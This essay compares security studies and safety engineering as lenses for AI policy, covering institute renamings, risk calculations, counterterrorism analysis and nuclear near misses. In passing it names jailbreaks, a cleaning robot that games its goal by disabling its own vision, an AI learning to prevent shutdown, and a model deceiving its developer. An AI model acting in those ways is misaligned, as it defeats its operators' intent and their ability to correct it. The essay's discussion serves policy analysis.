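# Security studies and safety engineering as guides to AI policy

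## What are the two traditions, and how did they reach AI policy?

Advice to governments on artificial intelligence (AI) draws on two older fields, international security studies and safety engineering. International security studies, which sits mostly within political science, deals with war, deterrence and the spread of weapons. It assumes an opponent who watches the defences and adjusts to them. Safety engineering developed around aircraft, chemical plants and reactors, where people die because a valve sticks or an operator misreads a dial, and where usually nobody intended the harm. Advice drawn from the two fields sometimes conflicts on who may buy advanced chips, whether a company may publish a model, what a test before release should establish, and who should be told when something goes wrong.

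A *security lens* begins with an intelligent opponent, and a *safety lens* begins with the unintended failure of a system, its operators and its organisation. These are types of analysis rather than camps, and many people use both. People within each tradition also disagree with one another.

### Two tests

One common way to separate safety from security is by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, the computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise may corrupt, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to check that it matches. This catches corruption from noise, but not an attacker who rewrites the message and computes a new checksum. To detect that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

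The other way to distinguish safety from security is by what needs protection. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that safety typically means protecting the world from the system, and security means protecting the system from attackers. They treat intent as a separate dimension.

In aviation, the two tests usually give the same result. Maintenance standards and operating procedures prevent accidents and protect passengers from a failing aircraft. Passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors protect the aircraft from people who mean harm. Qi and colleagues use this example and add that the two kinds of work need different expertise and resources.

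The tests conflict when an attacker uses a system to harm others. A hijacker who flies an airliner into a building intends the harm, so by the first test this is a security matter. But the people on the ground need protection from the aircraft, so by the second test it is a safety matter. Qi and colleagues treat such cases as a causal chain in which an attacker first compromises the system (a security failure) and the compromised system then hurts someone (a safety failure). This account doesn't fit cases where no system is compromised, such as when a fraudster asks a chatbot without safeguards for a batch of scam letters and the chatbot writes them.

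| Case | By intent | By what needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads a junction and hits a pedestrian | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a company's model | Security | Security |
| A fraudster has a chatbot write scam letters | Security | Safety |
| An engineer's mistake exposes private training data | Safety | Security |

Much confusion in AI policy comes from the scam-letter row. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts malicious use as a safety problem and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks. A reader who sorts risks by intent would classify much of that report as security.

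Qi and colleagues find a similar misunderstanding in the dispute over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its own safeguards. Critics say that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is too naive to be dangerous, so the jailbreak hardly matters. A security researcher can answer that the jailbreak still broke a property the system was supposed to have. They can both be right, because the critics are measuring harm to the world and the researcher is measuring the integrity of the system.

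### The communities

Scholars of international security mostly study states, which have no authority above them to enforce a bargain. Their basic unit of analysis is the *threat*, an actor with both the intent and the ability to cause harm. Deterrence targets intent by persuading an opponent that an attack would do it more harm than good. Nonproliferation targets ability by keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) summarises a classic definition of security that Arnold Wolfers gave the field in 1952. Security is objectively the absence of threats to the values a society has acquired and subjectively the absence of fear that someone will attack those values, and a country can have either without the other.

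Safety engineers work with *hazards*, which are states of a system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. An icy runway is a hazard even though nobody intends harm. Engineers guard against hazards by adding redundancy, so that a backup takes over when a part fails, and by investigating accidents so that later designs avoid them. Redundancy is vulnerable to common-mode failure, in which the backup has the same defect as the original. Singhal points out that copies of an AI model have this weakness, since a flaw in the model reaches every deployment at once. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on a society's values.

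Safety engineering has its own long disagreement about how much safety is achievable. Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, and that each added safeguard adds complexity. Nancy Leveson is more hopeful. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its people, and that engineers have to control it at that level.

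Information security, the protection of computers and data from attack, falls between the two traditions. Like international security specialists, its practitioners plan against adversaries, but these may be criminals or disgruntled employees as well as states, and they target the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Both groups also tend to plan for the worst case, whereas safety engineers more often estimate probabilities.

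AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually intend, began closer to safety engineering than to security studies. Qi and colleagues list it among the safety problems. One of their examples, which involves no attacker, is a cleaning robot that meets its goal of a mess-free room by disabling its own vision. A system that learns to prevent its operators from shutting it down is harder to classify. Since October 2026, the US government has had a term, *control incident*, for significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that break the limits its operator set.

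Some languages use a single word for both safety and security, such as *anquan* in Chinese and *bezopasnost* in Russian. Qi and colleagues warn that countries could agree to cooperate on "AI safety" and later find that they had different scopes in mind. A national cybersecurity standards committee wrote China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, and "security" would have been an equally fair translation in its English title.

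### How each entered AI policy

Lin and colleagues trace "AI safety" to discussions in the mid-2000s about keeping a hypothetical superintelligence beneficial to humanity. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues gave the phrase a more practical meaning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of a machine-learning system. Their problems included side effects, safe exploration and oversight that keeps up with the system. They acknowledged security as a closely related but separate field. That boundary no longer holds, because many people now use "AI safety" to cover deliberate misuse as well.

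American agencies kept the two traditions apart for longer. The National Science Foundation funded a programme on safe learning systems but excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that research instead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed "safe" and "secure" as separate characteristics in its 2023 framework for AI risk. It referred readers to transport and healthcare for lessons on safety, and to its own cybersecurity framework for security.

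Keeping safety and security separate can lead people to neglect attacks. US regulators already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance telling them to consider cyberattacks too, and Congress followed with legislation in 2022. Qi and colleagues see the same neglect in AI. They searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of those five referring to attacks on AI. A word count is crude evidence, since a developer can discuss attacks under the heading of safety, but the medical-device case suggests that the concern has some basis.

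National security specialists were entering AI policy separately. In 2018 the US Congress created a National Security Commission on AI, and by early 2019 analysts commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division draws attention to the last link in the causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding *structure*, which covers the incentives and pressures that a technology creates and those under which people build it. By their test, the cause of a risk is structural if the risk would not have fallen much had one person been more careful or less malicious.

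Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one reading, which historians still debate, this helped widen the war even though the railways worked as designed. AI might similarly destabilise nuclear deterrence. If it let a state track its rival's missiles and submarines much more closely, the rival could fear losing its ability to strike back, and even a defensively minded government might escalate early in a crisis.

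They also describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

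Misuse fits the security tradition and accidents fit the safety tradition, but both traditions already study structural risks. Scholars of international security have long studied how one state's defensive preparations alarm another, and an engineer of Leveson's school would treat the Uber crash as an ordinary organisational failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criticism applies to a simplified version of each tradition, though AI policy had mostly adopted that version.

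### What the renamings changed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Yet Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start.

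Critics took the change more seriously. One, quoted by the public-sector technology outlet UKAuthority, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from the institute's scope, and said the government had earlier committed to tackling a wider range of harms through it. Even if Hogarth was right that the new name altered little in the laboratory, the government could still be withdrawing that commitment. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days after Munich, Kyle (2025) assigned bias to other programmes in his department. He kept the institute responsible for considering risks that might come "from the models themselves", with no malicious user involved. The institute's remit therefore still included severe accidents but no longer included bias, although both are unintended. Ministers sorted harms more by how grave they thought them than by either of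 the two tests.

The United States has renamed its AI safety institute twice. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which contains neither "safety" nor "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but also promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. In February 2025 Chris Sestito, who founded the AI security company HiddenLayer, had worried in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* that people would come to treat AI safety as a censorship issue.

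Commentators disagreed about what Lutnick had done. Carvao (2025) called his language "somewhat contradictory" in an opinion piece the day after, and in July described a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the same core mission under a new name. Lutnick's list of tasks, which does not mention accidents, partly supports both readings. The centre would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

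The later renaming had little to do with safety or security. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that his reason was that AI had a branding problem. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of the order. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists almost word for word the tasks of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

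The centre's chain of command has also changed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI.

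### "The Conscience Fallacy"

Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in November 2026 that the mislabelling extends beyond the names of institutes to the *frontier safety frameworks* that leading AI companies publish. In these documents, companies set capability thresholds for their models and promise safeguards once a model crosses one. California requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Singhal claims that what companies call safety in them is security by engineering definitions.

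The argument compares the two ideas on three counts:

- **Reference.** Engineers judge safety against the risk that a society will tolerate. Computer scientists commonly define security against a policy that the system's owner writes, which divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones.
- **Scope.** Safety belongs to the whole system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse. Security mechanisms guard a boundary, often around a single component.
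- **End state.** Safety work can stop, at least for a time, when the remaining risk is tolerable. An adaptive adversary allows no such resting point.

AI companies write their own thresholds, judge their own safeguards to be sufficient, and focus on whether the model stays within its limits. Singhal compares this to keeping a gun in a locked safe. The gun is secure, but a society's safety from guns depends on laws, training and norms. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because someone has installed a conscience in its most visible part, the model.

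The argument about reference is the strongest. Meta commits in its framework to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. Under Guide 51, society makes that decision. The argument about scope is weaker, as Singhal partly concedes, because OpenAI now describes safeguards at every stage from training to deployment, and security engineers can also work across a whole system.

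The relabelling holds only under the definition of security used in computing. Wolfers's objective security does not depend on an owner's policy, and Singhal credits the frameworks only with Wolfers's subjective security, which is reassurance. The two ordinary tests also give different results. A company that sets a threshold for help with biological weapons is protecting the public from its model, which is safety by the second test. A model that deceives its developer with no outside attacker involved is an unintended failure, which is safety by the first test unless the model itself counts as the adversary. Singhal considers the three counts consistent with the line that engineers draw by intent, but the counts and that line give different results for the deceptive model.

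It is still true, more narrowly, that a developer can show that its model stays within the developer's own limits without showing that society would accept the remaining risk. Singhal accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary but leaves open how well they work.

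## Why do they measure risk differently?

Safety engineers usually work with averages and security analysts with worst cases, mainly because an attacker can react to a risk estimate. A valve fails at the same rate whatever engineers have calculated, but an attacker can find out which targets the defender thinks are safe and pick one of those.

### The two calculations

A safety engineer lists the ways in which a system could fail, multiplies the probability of each by the harm it would do, and adds up the results:

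R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here n is the number of failure modes on the list, pᵢ is the probability that failure mode i occurs in a given year, and hᵢ is the harm it does if it occurs, counted in deaths or some other common unit. R is the expected harm per year. The engineer compares R with a *risk threshold* T, the level of risk above which somebody has to act, and the system passes if R is no greater than T. Nuclear engineers built a method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, around sums of this kind.

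A security analyst looks instead for

min over d of [ max over a of L(d, a) ]

where d is one of the defences that the defender can afford, a is one of the attacks that the opponent can carry out, and L(d, a) is the loss when attack a meets defence d. The part in brackets finds the most damaging attack on each defence. The analyst then picks the defence for which that damage is smallest. Game theorists call this rule *minimax*. It contains no probabilities. It contains no threshold either, so it ranks the defences without showing whether the best of them is good enough.

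Qi and colleagues draw the same contrast. Accidental faults stay fairly stable over time, so with enough data engineers can estimate the risk of most of them reasonably well, although rare surprises still occur. But attackers keep changing their methods and target the weakest part of a system. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may occur every time when an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it.

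Machine learning uses both calculations. To build a chatbot's guardrails, developers collect harmful requests and train the model to be less likely to comply with them, which lowers the average risk over a fixed collection. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging alteration of each input, and the model trains on the altered inputs. Researchers largely dismiss a security defence if a single adaptive attack gets past it, whereas a safety measure that fails occasionally may still be a good one.

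### A choice between two safeguards

Suppose a system causes 100 equally serious accidental harms a year, and its owner can afford one of two safeguards. Safeguard A cuts the accidents to 1 a year but leaves a route that an attacker could use to cause 1,000 harms. Safeguard B cuts the accidents only to 50 a year but leaves no such route. If q is the probability that somebody uses the route in a given year, the expected harm is 1 + 1,000q with A and 50 with B. A is therefore better only while q is below 4.9%, or about one attack every twenty years.

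| Yearly probability of attack (q) | Expected harm with A | Expected harm with B | Lower expected harm | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 50 | A | B |
| 1% | 11 | 50 | A | B |
| 4.9% | 50 | 50 | Tie | B |
| 20% | 201 | 50 | B | B |

The worst-case rule selects B because its worst outcome is 50 harms rather than 1,001. The chance of an attack, q, doesn't affect the choice, even if it is one in a billion.

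Whether anyone attacks depends partly on what there is to attack, so we can no longer treat q as a fixed quantity like the chance of a lightning strike. The owner needs q(A), the probability of an attack once A is in place and attackers have had time to study it.

Suppose an analyst studies the records of similar systems, few of which had an open route, and estimates q, the yearly probability of an attack, at 1%. The expected harm is then 11 with safeguard A and 50 with safeguard B, so the owner installs A. Attackers find the open route, and q rises to 30%. The expected harm is now 301, six times what it would have been with B. The 1% may have been an accurate attack rate for the systems in the records, but those systems offered attackers much less.

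The dependence can also favour A. If the owner can credibly threaten to catch and punish anyone who uses the route, q(A) could be lower than the historical rate. A fixed estimate misses this effect too, as does the worst-case rule, which assumes that the opponent will attack regardless.

### How attackers undo an estimate

The most developed version of this criticism comes from counterterrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, national laboratories proposed that the new US Department of Homeland Security adopt the reactor engineers' method. Analysts multiplied three numbers for each target: threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does). Ezell and colleagues defended this practice in 2010, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism,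 natural hazards or machinery.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives several small hypothetical examples. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking carries out the third attack, avoiding the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them and the bottom two because they look too hard. The attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. Another attacker might trust the experts and attempt whatever they rank as most likely to succeed. Their ranking then comes true, but a random ranking would also come true if the attacker trusted it.

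Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. An attacker might have two plans, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 30% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can spend the whole budget against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the toll of either plan to 200,000. A defender who relies on a conventional assessment will expect the attacker to choose the plan more likely to succeed, and so will spend the whole budget against it.

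The attacker might instead find out in advance whether the favourite would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker switches to the long shot. Concentrated defences then save an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while split defences save 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 for when the attacker switches and succeeds). Brown and Cox acknowledge that if research could shift the odds only slightly, the attacker would stay with the favourite and the conventional advice would be right.

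They draw one lesson from this case that their own numbers don't support. They write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans thoroughly, since an attacker who learns that neither would work won't attack. Such research would reduce the number of attacks but raise the expected death toll, because the chance that at least one plan works is 72%, while an attacker who has to guess has a 60% chance of success.

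In another of their cases, a defender has records of two types of past attack and has the resources to strengthen the defences against only one. The attackers know that elite teams carried out some of the attacks, but the defender doesn't.

| Attackers | Type 1 attacks that succeeded | Type 2 attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All (what the defender sees) | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
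| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type 2 attacks work about twice as well as type 1 for elite and ordinary attackers alike, but elite teams have rarely tried them, so type 1 succeeds four times as often overall. The defender sees the overall figure and spends the money on stopping type 1. Once the new defences push attackers towards type 2, their success rate roughly doubles.

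*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) objects to multiplying the three numbers, partly because doing so ignores correlations between them. Suppose guards leave a site open on half of all days, and attackers come on half of all days. Multiplying the averages gives a successful attack on a quarter of days. But if the attackers come only when the site is open, they succeed on half of all days.

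Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that the alternative methods would work at full scale. In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox pointed out that analysts can't consider what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. They added that one counterexample refutes a general claim. The logic is sound, but invented counterexamples can't show how often the formula misleads people in practice. For that, Brown and Cox rely on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting. They read it as showing that experts' probabilities for the actions of foreign leaders and combatants were slightly less useful than random guesses.

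### Planning for an opponent who reacts

Cox instead proposes modelling the attacker as a second decision-maker. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best after that response. In the safeguard example, the owner would ask whether the route left open by A is worth an attacker's effort. If it is, q(A) is close to 1 and the owner should install B. If the likely punishment outweighs the gain, q(A) is close to 0 and the owner should install A. This attacker-defender game can lead the owner to choose A, which the worst-case rule never would, because it allows the attacker to have goals other than doing the defender as much damage as possible.

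The drawback is that the defender has to know the attacker's goals and what the attacker knows. When the defender doesn't, Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*. The defender specifies every combination of attack probabilities consistent with the evidence, which Brown and Cox call an uncertainty set, and picks the defence with the smallest worst-case expected harm. If the owner can justify a range of 1% to 3% for q(A), the highest expected harm with A is 31, and the owner should choose A. If the evidence allows anything from 1% to 10%, the highest expected harm with A is 101, and the owner should choose B.

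Both original formulas are special cases of robust optimisation. The owner compares expected harms, as a safety engineer would, if the uncertainty set for q is a single number, and gets the worst-case answer if the set runs from 0 to 1. Much of the disagreement between the two traditions is therefore about how narrow a range for q anyone can justify.

The owner who assumes the full range and picks B accepts 49 extra accidental harms every year, or 980 over twenty years, to avoid an attack that may never come. If switching the system off were an option, its worst case would be zero harm, so the rule would recommend switching off almost any useful technology. To avoid this, the analyst has to include in L what people lose by going without the system.

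Schneier made a similar objection to counterterrorism spending in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*. Deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have had to rise 35-fold to reach a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 per person, the level at which regulators conventionally start to treat a risk as unacceptable. Schneier concluded that terrorism outside war zones did too little damage to justify spending much more on counterterrorism. This is a fair reply to anyone who plans only for the worst case. However, it projects a past attack rate forward, which Brown and Cox distrust, and that rate was low partly because of whatever defences already worked.

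Worst-case thinking can also lead people to neglect useful safeguards. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation preoccupied with determined adversaries might overlook cheap measures that reduce accidents even though such adversaries can get around them. They cite earlier research in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made image classifiers more robust to ordinary image corruption. Similarly, chatbot guardrails reduce accidental harm even though jailbreaks defeat them.

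### Where a threshold comes from

The safety calculation needs a value for T, which no list of failure modes can supply. Nuclear regulators began without one, using an approach closer to the security analyst's. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) recounts that designers had to protect a reactor against the "maximum credible accident" and could ignore anything worse as incredible. Engineers had only intuition to judge which accidents were credible, and one they dismissed might still matter a great deal if it could kill enough people. Probabilistic assessment was meant to replace that intuition with estimates.

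Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors, helped pioneer the method. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which Starr considered equivalent to the routine risks that people normally accept. The target for designers was 10⁻⁸. Since nobody could observe a risk that small directly, engineers would have to estimate it from the design, and the gap between target and bound left room for error. Starr also wanted a plant's operating costs to include compensation for the people living nearby, because they bore most of the risk.

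Starr's abstract gives the lower target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. Among a million neighbours, the two figures amount to one death a century and one a decade. Khlaaf and West quote both in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* without comment, so the error is Starr's or the journal's. The correct figure is probably 10⁻⁸, because Solomon and Nelson, writing a year later, also record it and put the target a factor of 10,000 below the upper bound, which is correct only if the target is 10⁻⁸.

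They thought a gap that wide might cancel the benefit of having a number. A committee advising the US nuclear regulator had tentatively proposed a goal and an upper limit for early deaths that were only a factor of five apart. Yet an attacker can raise the probability of a fault far beyond even Starr's margin. If engineers correctly estimate that probability at one in a million and an attacker can trigger the fault at will, its probability during an attack is a million times higher than they calculated, a hundred times more than the margin allows.

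Starr's upper bound also depends on a debatable idea of what people accept. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's earlier work, distinguished two ways to find out which risks a society will accept. Researchers can survey people or infer their preferences from statistics on the risks they already live with. Starr's comparison with routine living uses the second method, so it can count a risk as accepted when people never had the chance to refuse it.

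A limit on each person's yearly risk also leaves out how deaths are distributed across accidents. In the sum R, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Safety engineers therefore often set a separate limit on *societal risk*, the probability of a single event with many deaths.

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, hold up Starr's work as a model for AI. By their account, Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and society's decision-makers should then decide how much of it to accept. They object that AI companies now do both. This supports Singhal's complaint that developers judge for themselves which catastrophic risks are acceptable.

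They oversimplify the history, though, when they write that the first risk analyses "cemented societally accepted risk thresholds". Solomon and Nelson found about 90 competing criteria and little agreement among them. The proposed limits on core meltdowns alone ranged from about one in 2 million reactor-years to one in 200, and the reactors then operating were unsafe by some of these limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not yet defined legal terms such as "adequate" and "reasonable" numerically. The nuclear case is evidence that a public authority should choose the threshold, but weaker evidence that the choice will be easy.

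## What happened when both governed nuclear weapons?

Since 1945, strategists and safety engineers have both shaped how the United States handles nuclear weapons, and enough of the records are now open for outsiders to study the results. Strategists wanted an arsenal that no surprise attack could disable, while engineers wanted bombs that wouldn't explode if the aircraft carrying them crashed.

### Always and never

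Political leaders asked the US military for weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use and never explode otherwise. The political scientist Feaver (2017) calls this the *always/never dilemma* in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. An enemy who believed a first strike could disable the arsenal would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, so deterrence requires weapons that still work after a devastating attack. But a single accidental or unauthorised explosion could start the war the weapons exist to deter.

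American designers worked on "never" in several ways. Sensing devices inside a warhead block detonation unless the warhead goes through the exact sequence of physical effects, such as spin and changes in altitude, that accompanies a real attack. Dropping the warhead on a runway therefore doesn't set it off. *Permissive action links* are coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from using a weapon. Strategists want the weapons to be available but also want to keep them out of the wrong hands, so the dilemma doesn't simply set safety against security.

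Each demand makes the other harder to meet. If an attack cuts communications before the codes go out, crews can't unlock their weapons, and in Feaver's phrase the system would "fail impotent". Leaders can prevent that by giving junior commanders the codes and the authority in advance. A strike on Washington would then not prevent retaliation, but many more people could start a nuclear war, including an officer who misread a confused battle. Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that delegating this authority early in a crisis also makes escalation between rivals more likely.

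Strict controls can fail for more ordinary reasons. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which subordinates who can't do their jobs under tight restrictions find ways around them, and their superiors don't know or don't fully understand what has changed. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives an everyday example in which the most dedicated workers prop open the locked doors that slow them down.

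### Two theories of accidents

Whether any organisation can meet both demands depends partly on a dispute about accidents in general. Perrow's *normal accident theory* holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see. It has *tight coupling* when one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetabling error can wait a few days, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

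Perrow argues that better management can't make a system safe if it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Operators who face an unexpected interaction need the freedom to investigate and improvise. But in a tightly coupled system they need to follow central instructions exactly, because there is no time to recover from a wrong guess.

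Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They had studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, including air traffic control and US aircraft carriers. *High-reliability theory*, which grew out of this work, attributes such records to leaders who put safety first, backups for parts and people, constant training, and learning from mistakes. Its answer to Perrow's dilemma is that if everyone has absorbed the same training and culture, junior staff can decide on the spot and still do what their superiors would have wanted.

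### Sagan's test

US nuclear forces seemed to support the optimists, since they got through the Cold War without an accidental war or an accidental nuclear explosion. That record could reflect good organisation or luck. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives for near misses that might show which.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Air Force dispersed nuclear-armed interceptors to smaller airfields, including Volk Field in Wisconsin, so that a Soviet strike couldn't hit them all together. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon that ordered the interceptors to take off. The pilots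 knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. The interceptors were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights, to stop them.

The alarm and the dispersal of aircraft were sensible precautions against saboteurs and a first strike, respectively. Combined with a wiring mistake in another state, they nearly put nuclear weapons in the air over the United States for no reason.

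Sagan's other main case began with a backup for the radar at Thule, in Greenland, which the United States used to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If the radar went silent, commanders wouldn't know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications link had failed. The Air Force therefore kept a B-52 bomber, armed with four hydrogen bombs, circling nearby so that its crew could report whether the base was still there.

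On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the bomber's cabin after a crew member put seat cushions near a heating vent. The crew bailed out, one of them died, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan asked what commanders would have seen if the aircraft had hit the base and a bomb had detonated. They would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, while separate sensors detected a nuclear blast. One fire would have produced three apparently independent signs of a Soviet attack. Good bomb design made this unlikely, but the patrol had made it possible.

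Sagan concluded that normal accident theory described the US arsenal better. In the abstract of a conference paper also called *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons: extra safety devices often introduce hidden faults that disable several parts at once, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly, and members of the organisation protect their own interests instead of learning from accidents. He didn't blame incompetence, and he writes at the end of the book that the military had been asked "to do the impossible" and had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

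Perrow unsurprisingly called Sagan's book extraordinary, since it supported his theory, but Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, also praised it as the most painstaking study of nuclear weapons safety yet written. Todd La Porte, a leader of the Berkeley group, objected in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had turned the group's account of a few unusual organisations into a general theory it hadn't proposed.

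The near misses can also be read in two ways. At Volk Field the precautions misfired, but somebody noticed and stopped the aircraft, as a high-reliability theorist would hope. Sagan's cases show that the clean record didn't come from smooth operations, but we can't tell from them how likely a catastrophe was, because nobody knows how many more safeguards would have had to fail.

### When more guards mean less security

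After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards around American nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure, because extra people, like extra parts, can create new ways for everything to fail at once.

Sagan begins with aircraft engines. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on any one of its n engines, that each engine fails with probability p, and that a share c of those failures, such as fires, destroys the whole aircraft. The chance of a crash is then

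1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ

The expression before the plus sign is the chance that at least one engine fails destructively. The last term is the chance that every engine fails harmlessly, leaving the aircraft without power. Sagan sets c at 40%. The results below use a p of 10%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers readable.

| Engines | Chance of a crash if no failure spreads | Chance of a crash if 40% of failures destroy the aircraft |
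|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 15.1% |

In this analysis, a plane is safest with two engines, and three are worse than one. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines. Each additional guard might secretly work for the attackers, just as each additional engine might catch fire.

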